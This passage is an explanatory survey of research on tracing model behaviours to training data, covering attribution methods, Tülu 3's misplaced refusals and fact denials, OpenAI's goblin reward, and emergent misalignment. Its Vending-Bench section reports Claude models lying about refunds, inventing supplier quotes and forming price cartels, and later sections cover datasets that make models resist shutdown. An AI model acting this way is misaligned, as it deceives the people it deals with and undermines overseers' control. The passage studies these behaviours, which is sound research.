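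TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. On a harder task with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method scored above 32%. BM25 did well throughout, mainly because each invented fact had its own unusual words.

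Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to two design choices. A method normally averages its score over a whole document, so the few words that state the fact get lost among the rest. The standard loss makes this worse:

**gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss**

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. When p is 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. So once a model has learned a fact well, the words it learned the fact from add almost nothing to the score. Switching to the log-odds loss removes the factor of 1 − p. In one case, this moved a document that stated the fact from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

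The second fix is to count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. One dataset had 50 documents per fact, along with irrelevant lookalikes. On it, Grad-Dot found 1% of the correct documents with neither fix, 30% with this fix alone, 35% with the new loss alone, and 100% with both. Across six methods, using both added 35 to 72 percentage points.

The team also tested the methods on real facts from an older benchmark. They removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. A larger drop means the method had found documents that mattered. The new loss function increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both fixes, the drop rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, so that fix may suit short invented facts better than ordinary text. All of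 these tests used answers one token long, so they don't show how well the fixes work for longer outputs, such as a paragraph of bad advice.

### How far the methods agree

If different methods picked out the same examples, an investigator could use whichever needs the least compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words.

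Methods from different families mostly disagreed. When Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, their accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Guessing would get 50%. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on similarity of meaning. They conclude that methods from the same family can partly replace each other, but can't replace methods from another family.

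Even this may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate formula for each query, and the formula can reverse the order, so a method that ranked every document exactly backwards would count as agreeing perfectly. That could explain why gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other's selections well even though their rankings of all the documents had almost no correlation.

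Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, since they can share a mistake. But the disagreement between methods matters to anyone who wants to pay authors or blame sources for their influence on a model. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a dishonest person could try several methods and report the one that gives the desired answer.

### When only retraining will do

An attribution score is a reasonable way to choose which documents to read first, but the firm test of whether a model would have behaved differently without certain data is still to remove the data and retrain. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this the "ground-truth definition" of influence in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their own method trains the model a little towards an output and a little away from it, then picks the training examples whose loss changes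 most. To check it, they retrained a small model of literary texts without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages it picked. This made the output harder to predict than removing the passages chosen by BM25 or TrackStar did. They had the resources to run this check on only four outputs.

Retraining can also give misleading results. A single comparison may reflect only chance, so Yu and colleagues averaged over eight runs. If fifty documents state a fact, removing one will probably change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all fifty, so an investigator has to remove the whole group. Removing an equal number of random documents in a separate run provides a useful comparison. Retraining is too expensive for a large model's pretraining data, and the realistic options are to study fine-tuning data, use small models, or rerun part of the training from a checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues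 did.

There is also a philosophical objection to retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining shows what would happen on average with other data, whereas a user may want to know what is going on inside the particular model that gave the answer. Both questions are sensible, but a developer deciding whether to delete a dataset needs to know what would happen on average without it.

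Deleting training examples with high influence scores may not change a model's behaviour as predicted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether four models with up to 7 billion parameters admit that a question has no reliable answer. The researchers used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to help this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to harm it most. They then deleted the examples or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

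Deletion worked better for the facts Yu and colleagues studied and for Kowal and colleagues' datasets, in which half the examples were bad, possibly because a fact has a limited number of sources and the bad examples were easy to remove in bulk. A model's willingness to say "I don't know" may come from a great many examples that each contribute a little, including some from pretraining, so deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would leave most of them in place.

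Luo and colleagues had more success when they kept the selected prompts and rewrote the responses. The models admitted ignorance more often when the new responses were versions of "I don't know", and less often when they were direct answers. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples. The result shows that developers can use influence scores to find examples worth rewriting, even when the scores wrongly predict the effect of deleting those examples. It doesn't show that the original responses had caused the behaviour, because the new ones taught the models something different. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly cautions that the examples with the most influence on a model so far may not be the best ones to train it on next.

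## Finding the cause of unwanted behaviour in post-training data

Luo and colleagues chose the behaviour they wanted to change before they began. Developers usually start with less information, such as a complaint that a chatbot does something odd. Tülu 3, for instance, refused to answer ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 and published all the post-training data, so anyone can search it for the phone's name. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Chunky Post-Training* and found several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13. The makers of those examples apparently wanted to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to avoid questions about the phone instead.

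A full investigation has six steps:

1. Notice the behaviour.
2. Measure how often it happens.
3. Find where it clusters, for example in certain prompts, settings or checkpoints.
4. Search the training data for examples that resemble those cases.
5. Form a hypothesis about which data taught the behaviour.
6. Change that data, retrain, and measure again.

The iPhone search stopped at the fifth step, before retraining, which the researchers reached for only two other behaviours. The explanation is still very likely right, since it is hard to think of another reason for the model to refuse questions about a phone that had been on sale for two years.

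### Behaviours in the wrong place

When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Haiku also said no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but it never did so in 20 tries with the wording "Is it true that 2+5=7?". When a parent wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 after accidentally locking a child in a room, the model mistook the message for a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

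Haiku can add, and contradicting people is useful when they are wrong, but the model does it at the wrong times. Murray and colleagues attribute this to how developers assemble post-training data. Developers combine many datasets, or "chunks", each of which teaches one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples show the behaviour but seldom include cases where the model should not do it. If the prompts in a chunk share an accidental feature, like a formal tone or a particular layout, the model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to that feature.

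To find such failures, the team built a search tool called SURF. It needs only a written description of the failure and the ability to send prompts to a model, so it works on commercial chatbots too. SURF starts from a large list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that each combine up to five features. The chatbot answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF saves the worst failures and adds up the scores for each feature:

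**weight of a feature = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain it**

A feature that appears in two saved prompts, which scored 90 and 70, gets a weight of 160, while a feature that appears in only one, which scored 40, gets a weight of 40. The next round picks the first feature four times as often as the second. After up to 20 rounds, the prompts concentrate on whatever makes the model fail.

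SURF found failures in all seven models in the study, but not every kind of failure in every model. All 75 of the final prompts meant to trigger refusals of harmless requests did so in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Prompts meant to make the model wrongly contradict the user succeeded 85% of the time with Tülu 3 and between 9% and 52% of the time with the commercial models. SURF keeps the prompts that fail, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Tülu 3 may also look worse than it is, because the team took its list of features from Tülu 3's own training prompts. The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers reworded each of the most effective prompts 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version, the average failure rate mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

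### How TURF searches for the cause

Searching for "iPhone 13" works because the cue is a name, but a text search would not help with a cue like "formal tone", which can appear in any number of wordings. TURF, the team's second tool, therefore searches descriptions of the training examples. Before any investigation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response in the SFT data. The software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" fall in the same group.

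Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies with a long answer full of code. TURF then takes four steps:

1. **Describe what went wrong.** A language model that doesn't know about the complaint lists ten features of the answer. Another, which does know, picks the three most responsible, such as "provides code examples". When the team used one model for both jobs, it tended to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which is no use as a search term.
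2. **Find similar responses.** For each chosen feature, TURF finds the 1,000 closest response descriptions in the training data.
3. **Count what their prompts have in common.** It looks up the prompts that went with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt features occurs.
4. **Match the failing prompt.** It assigns each feature of the user's prompt to a group, and names the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

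For the mergesort answer, "mentions a programming concept" occurred 847 times out of 1,000, and "is in Korean" occurred 3 times. TURF would conclude that Tülu 3 had learned to write code whenever a prompt mentions programming, even if the user asks it not to.

The counts can mislead, because a feature that is common throughout the training data gets a high count for any behaviour. If 80% of all the training prompts were in English, "is in English" would get a count of about 800 whatever the model had done wrong. A count is more informative when compared with the number expected by chance.

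### Formal words, false parents and imaginary tools

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with computer code if the user wrote in a formal style. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" shows how the model could have learned this unintended association. It occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those occurrences are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca, so code usually followed the word in training.

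Tülu 3 also sometimes attributed other companies' models to Ai2. Of the roughly 940,000 prompts in the SFT data, 220 teach the model who made it. TURF's count for "asks about the creator of an AI model" was 212, which is lower than the 831 but far above the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, because such prompts are so rare in the data. The examples apparently taught Tülu 3 to answer "Ai2" to any question about who made a chatbot. The data also needed a few prompts about who made other models, such as Claude.

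The third case affected test scores. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, accounts for 6.8% of the SFT data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, appears in 65% of its responses. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it follows these examples, it writes the code and then makes up the result.

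To test whether LaTeX was the cue, Murray and colleagues added it to problems from another maths collection, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers. This didn't change what the problems meant, but Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and got more of them wrong. The model had kept the habit even after RL on maths problems, which rewards correct answers and might have been expected to discourage invented ones.

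In a similar experiment, the team added headings such as "Context:" to 1,500 logic questions, imitating some exercises in Tülu 3's data that ask for a one-word answer. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average, often skipping its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions resemble something in the training data, regardless of whether the data contains the answers.

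Both experiments changed the prompt and not the training. They show that the layout triggers the behaviour, but the evidence that the model learned it from a particular dataset is still correlational.

### The man who did not invent the lightning rod

The best evidence about training data comes from Tülu 3's habit of denying true facts. Someone who asked it when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod could get the reply that Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. (He did.)

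Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts from the CoCoNot dataset, which teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask about inventions, all with a false premise. For example, one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response is that he didn't. A model could learn from these to check who invented what. It could also learn to deny the premise of every "When did X invent Y?" question, since that would fit all 250 examples too.

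The researchers tested this by training models on data with different numbers of these rejections and of examples in which the inventor is right and the assistant simply answers. Removing rejections made the models deny fewer true facts, as did keeping the rejections and adding the other examples. Every version still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time, so both changes preserved the skill that the rejections were supposed to teach.

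They also trained models with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Without it, the models denied true facts less often overall. The 250 examples were therefore only part of the cause, and thousands of other prompts about different subjects had made the model more argumentative in general. An investigator who deleted only the 250 would have fixed less than expected. A search for similar examples would probably have missed the other prompts, since they have nothing to do with inventions.

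The cause is even clearer for a harmless behaviour in Tülu 3, which tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows 93% of such problems in the training data, in more than 100,000 examples. When the researchers trained models on the same problems with the phrase deleted, the models never used it, which also rules out Llama 3.1's unpublished pretraining data as the source. Models trained on a mix of examples with and without the phrase used it at intermediate rates.

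### After SFT

TURF searches only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. If the cause is in the preference data or the reward, TURF will still return its best match from the SFT data, and an investigator could easily mistake that match for the cause.

Training after SFT also changes the habits a model learned during SFT. Murray and colleagues compared the SFT, DPO and final RL checkpoints of the smallest Tülu 3 model on three habits. One was giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. For example, when asked how many planets there are, Tülu 3 lists all eight in English but gives just the number in Malay. Some habits became stronger after SFT and others weaker. They generally didn't disappear, and the team found no way to predict the changes. Larger versions of Tülu 3, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, had learned the same kinds of habit.

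The invention experiment retrained models without the full RL process, so it shows what models learn from the SFT examples but not how strong the effect would be in a finished chatbot. The tests also used single questions with no earlier conversation. Adding almost any earlier conversation made Tülu 3 deny fewer true facts, even if that conversation was itself made up of denials. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, greatly reduced the failures that SURF found in Claude, so someone who tests the model without them will see more of these failures than most users do.

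### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. While the company was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to add those words to the list. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using them in metaphors, such as calling a bug in code a little goblin. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue the matter for a few months.

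Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they clustered. ChatGPT offered several personalities at the time, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this difference was to be expected, because Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

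The instructions could not explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined its RL records. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If these words had no effect on the score, the figure would probably be about 50%.

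This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. The responses being compared differed in more than one word, and those with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the playfulness may have raised the reward instead. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same response and scoring it again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test. Under either explanation, training on that reward makes goblins more common.

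OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions, though they remained far more common with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from one personality to the others. It also says that reusing data would make this worse, because some of the well-rewarded responses the model writes during RL mention goblins, and the company later uses some of the model's responses as SFT examples. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

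Someone who had only that SFT data would have seen only part of the cause. A simple text search could have found the goblins, and those examples presumably reinforced the habit. But deleting them would have left the reward in place, and the next round of RL could have produced more goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training data with creature words. Filtering out every animal word would have been a mistake, because most mentions of frogs were in text that was actually about frogs. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the habit having spread into the shared data. By then, OpenAI could only add an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention goblins.

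### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Goblins are mostly a nuisance. Anthropic traced something more serious, lying, to training that was supposed to make its model better at business.

The public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses. The model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible by running a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates and sets prices. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all behaved badly in these simulations. Their misconduct included forming price cartels and lying about having paid refunds, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The testers found no deception and less price-fixing in Opus 4.8, which was released six weeks after Opus 4.7.

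In a short passage on Andon Labs' results, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with hostile AI agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left this training out of Opus 4.8.

The model also got worse at business. These are the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

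| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, and Andon Labs found the same. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and Opus 4.7 got prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. But the missing training probably doesn't fully explain the loss. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 did about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled up its memory and forced it to condense its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things. The High setting is probably a better guide to how much the missing training hurt performance.

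There may have been another drawback. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to fool with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) strongly suspects that this was because the model no longer practised against hostile agents. That is plausible, but it is his inference, not Anthropic's finding.

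Anthropic's explanation is hard to assess from outside, because the passage does not describe any experiment linking the training to the lying. The company itself can inspect its training closely. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from RL, had Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate how worrying they were, and had researchers read summaries and transcripts. It could also have trained two versions of a model, one with the business tasks and one without. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 gives much weaker evidence than such an experiment would, because successive models differ in many ways. Opus 4.6 had also lied in Vending-Bench, and the passage mentions the business training only for Opus 4.7.

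It is also unclear which half of the training caused the behaviour. Practice in negotiating hard seems more likely to reward lying than practice in spotting scams. If so, Anthropic could have kept the scam-spotting practice. The invention experiment suggests that Anthropic could instead keep the tasks and add cases that show where the behaviour should stop, such as negotiations that reward a good price only if the model got it honestly. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without harming the model's ethics.

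Later models suggest that this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist. It still earned less than Opus 4.7. In other business simulations, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though with so few runs some of that gap could be chance. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached a record average of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the same fault or a new one without knowing whether Anthropic brought back the old business training.

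### How firmly each team established a cause

| | Denied inventions | Goblins | Dishonesty in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team could see | All of Tülu 3's post-training data, of which it searched the SFT part | User traffic, RL responses and their scores, SFT data | Training tasks and transcripts |
| Best published evidence | Retrained models, with only the relevant examples changed | A reward that favoured creature words, and a matching rise during training | Anthropic's statement, and better behaviour in the next model |
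| Who can check it | Anyone with enough computing power | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The outsiders' case is the strongest, even though they had the least information, because they could change one set of examples, keep everything else the same, and count the denials. OpenAI made several changes at about the same time and published no comparison between models trained with and without the Nerdy reward. Its account is still convincing, because the clustering, the scores and the spread during training all point to that reward. Anthropic may have equally good evidence, but readers can't check it.

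A developer doesn't always need to prove that a suspicious reward is the cause before removing it. If the reward is of little value, removing it takes less work than running an experiment, and OpenAI lost little by retiring one personality. Anthropic had more to lose, since customers who use Claude to buy things would like it to recognise a scam, so it had more reason to find out exactly which part of the training was responsible. Timing also matters. OpenAI first counted the goblins in November but didn't trace them to a reward until after GPT-5.5 had started training, which was too late to keep them out of that model's data.

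## Predicting a model's behaviour by reading its training data

Anyone who had searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for "goblin" before training could have guessed that the model would talk about goblins. Other side effects are harder to foresee because the data contains no mention of the behaviour the model learns. The business training that Anthropic linked to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 may be an example. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately produced many more such effects, partly to test whether a person or program can read a whole dataset and predict what a model will learn from it.

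### Insecure code, old bird names and lists of numbers

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident. They fine-tuned models on programming examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes the user never asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also began to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that results from training on one narrow fault. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

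Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that came with a harmless reason, such as teaching. So the security holes can't be the whole cause. The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives faulty code to a person who trusts it. Someone who read the data beforehand would probably have predicted correctly that the model would write bad code, but missed the more important change in its behaviour.

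Training on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice or even unpopular tastes, has similar effects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give an example from a dataset of tastes in which the assistant admits to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". The effect can be small. After they trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad medical advice, about 4.5% of its answers to the eight questions from the original study were both coherent and misaligned.

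Betley and other colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on outdated bird names behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. Like Tülu 3's examples about inventions, this data could teach a narrow lesson (some old names for birds) or a broad one (writing about everything as a person of that period would), and reading it doesn't show which one the model will learn.

In subliminal learning, the data contains no visible trace of the trait at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

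1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes outputs "cats". Worse traits can also pass between models. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can pick up a tendency to favour murder from other models' training data.

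Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one test, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the numbers in training. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, the effect disappeared. That is reassuring about some models, though earlier work had reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose training method is not public. Because the effect depends on instructions, a developer could also test a model with the wrong ones and miss a trait that appears later.

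### Mass-producing surprises

These cases came from individual research projects, which is too slow a way to collect enough of them for testing theories. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, therefore automated the search. They require a dataset to have three properties, and use language models to measure each one:

| Property | Test |
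|---|---|
| It produces the behaviour | Fine-tune a small Qwen model on the data and ask it 75 to 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scores how clearly each answer shows the behaviour. |
| It looks natural | GPT-5.6 Terra compares pairs of datasets and picks the one that looks more like real post-training data. |
| It is hard to predict | Three versions of GPT-5.6 read the data and choose which of eight behaviours it will produce. The more of them that choose wrongly, the more surprising the dataset. |

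A dataset passes the first test if the average score is above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model and at least three answers show some of the behaviour. The other two properties have no cutoff in the final selection, so the collection includes datasets whose effects are easy to predict by reading them.

The eight behaviours are encouraging self-harm, approving of drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the nineteenth century, getting upset when criticised, pushing people towards academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

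Most of the datasets have about 150 examples. Some came from a search that repeatedly edited written descriptions of datasets and kept the most successful ones. Others came from a model trained to rewrite ordinary answers, or from methods based on subliminal learning. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed.

One of the drunk-driving datasets includes everyday questions about cooking and arithmetic, which the assistant answers in a cheerful, reassuring tone. For example, it tells a tired cook that there is "absolutely no need" to brown the sausages first. After training on this dataset, the model showed at least a hint of the drunk-driving behaviour in 27 of 80 answers, which none of the three versions of GPT-5.6 had predicted. The model may have learned to reassure people in general, including about driving home after drinking. However, this explanation came after the result was known, and it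 would be just as easy to explain behaviours that never appeared in the same way.

The figure of 6,575 is somewhat high. Ye and colleagues later found that models fine-tuned on ordinary post-training data also passed the first test for some behaviours, so they made the test stricter for a second collection. When they retrained on 540 datasets from that collection, only 75% passed even the original, easier threshold again, so the weaker effects may partly be due to chance.

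However, most of the effects don't depend on the particular model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the first collection, and 72% of the datasets produced their intended behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets that all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, and 53% for those that none had. Some of the most surprising datasets may therefore be hard to predict because their effects are specific to one small model.

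### What the scores of 63% and 86% mean

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers, mostly PhD students, to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each person read eight of them, plus a ninth with an obvious effect to check that they were paying attention. Four failed the check, and the remaining 21 made 168 predictions, each chosen from the list of eight behaviours.

They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, which is odd for a question with eight possible answers. The reason is that most datasets turned out to produce several of the behaviours. After the study, Ye and colleagues decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset produced, so on average about half of the options were correct. They also give the scores under the original rule, which accepts only the behaviour that the dataset was designed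 to produce:

| | Any behaviour produced | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol reads data. About 67% of the datasets made the small Qwen model resist shutdown, so always answering "resisting shutdown" without reading the data would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to name the intended behaviour in 82 of 192 trials. It answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of those trials and got credit for 44 of those answers.

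The model still did much better than the researchers in the second column, which is more informative. Some of its lead may come from how briefly the researchers looked at the data. They saw ten examples unless they asked for more, and typically spent under three minutes on a dataset.

None of these scores shows how predictable ordinary training data is. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that look harmless and mislead the reader, and a developer's real data has not gone through such a search. They also chose the 64 datasets by difficulty. For each behaviour, they took two datasets that none of the three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified, two that one version had, two that two versions had, and two that all three had. This fixes the average score of the three versions in advance:

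**average score = (0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 4 = 50%**

A sample chosen this way would give 50% whether the models were good or bad at the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so its 57% largely reflects the choice of datasets.

Comparing easy datasets with hard ones avoids this problem. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three versions had identified, but only 5 points above chance on datasets that none of them had identified. People and models tend to miss the same effects, so a human reviewer would probably catch fewer of the effects an AI reviewer missed than a developer might hope.

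### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

In that test, everyone knew that each dataset produced one of eight behaviours, but a developer with new data doesn't know whether it will produce any. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of estimating the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given type of failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. They collected more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

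Leading models did badly when simply asked whether the failure would appear. On a test set in which it appeared half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the multiple-choice test, which shows how much easier it is to predict what will go wrong after being told that something will.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by combining four numbers:

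- how often this type of failure appeared after other training runs;
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards it, as judged by language models that inspect the data;
- the highest such rating that the dataset gets for *any* type of failure;
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

A simple statistical formula, fitted to the results for weaker models, turned these numbers into a probability that the failure would appear. It was right 69.7% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that, given a random case where the failure appeared and another where it didn't, the formula gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time. It relied almost entirely on the third number, so it mostly measured whether a dataset was bad in general, and a dataset that strongly encourages one failure tends to cause others too.

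The method is less useful for deciding which examples to delete. Chen and colleagues tried it on 1,000 conversations that had passed content moderation, taken from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. Deleting the examples it flagged usually made the fine-tuned models choose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions, but deleting the same number at random sometimes worked as well. In longer, open-ended conversations, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's misbehaviour score by 0.09 with the flagged examples deleted and by 0.13 with them included, a difference within the margin of error.

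An overall rate of misalignment is also a flawed target for forecasts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with similar rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that the rate depends on the judge and the questions. Forecasting 16 failures separately, as Chen and colleagues do, partly avoids this problem. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead studies how training affects a model's broad values, and notes that training on particular good traits can also improve behaviour widely.

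### Imitating the training inside the model

A language model may react to patterns in the data that it can't describe when asked. In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a way to use this. Their method imitates the effect of training without changing any parameters:

1. Run the untrained model on examples from the dataset, and record its internal activity at the last token of each.
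2. Average these recordings, layer by layer, so that whatever the examples share remains and their differences mostly cancel out.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the average to its activity while it answers.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour.

The third step is:

**new activity = normal activity + α × average activity on the dataset**

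The number α sets how strongly the data influences the answer. The model answers as usual when α = 0 and writes nonsense when α is too large.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets designed to give a model a hidden preference. People and language models had screened the examples to remove any visible link to the preference, and both a keyword search and GPT-4o failed to detect it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the favourite:

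| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but was far too low, at 22% compared with an actual 98%. For New York, the forecast was an increase, but the actual figure fell. Wang and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

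Even the good forecasts look better than they should, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value is best. Also, every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source. A real dataset might have a few hundred such examples among a million ordinary ones, and averaging would dilute them.

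The method was also less informative about insecure code. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of test prompts before training, 45.4% after training on insecure code and 47.9% after training on *secure* code. The forecasts were close, at about 45% for both, but this experiment showed no sign of the special danger of insecure code for the method to predict.

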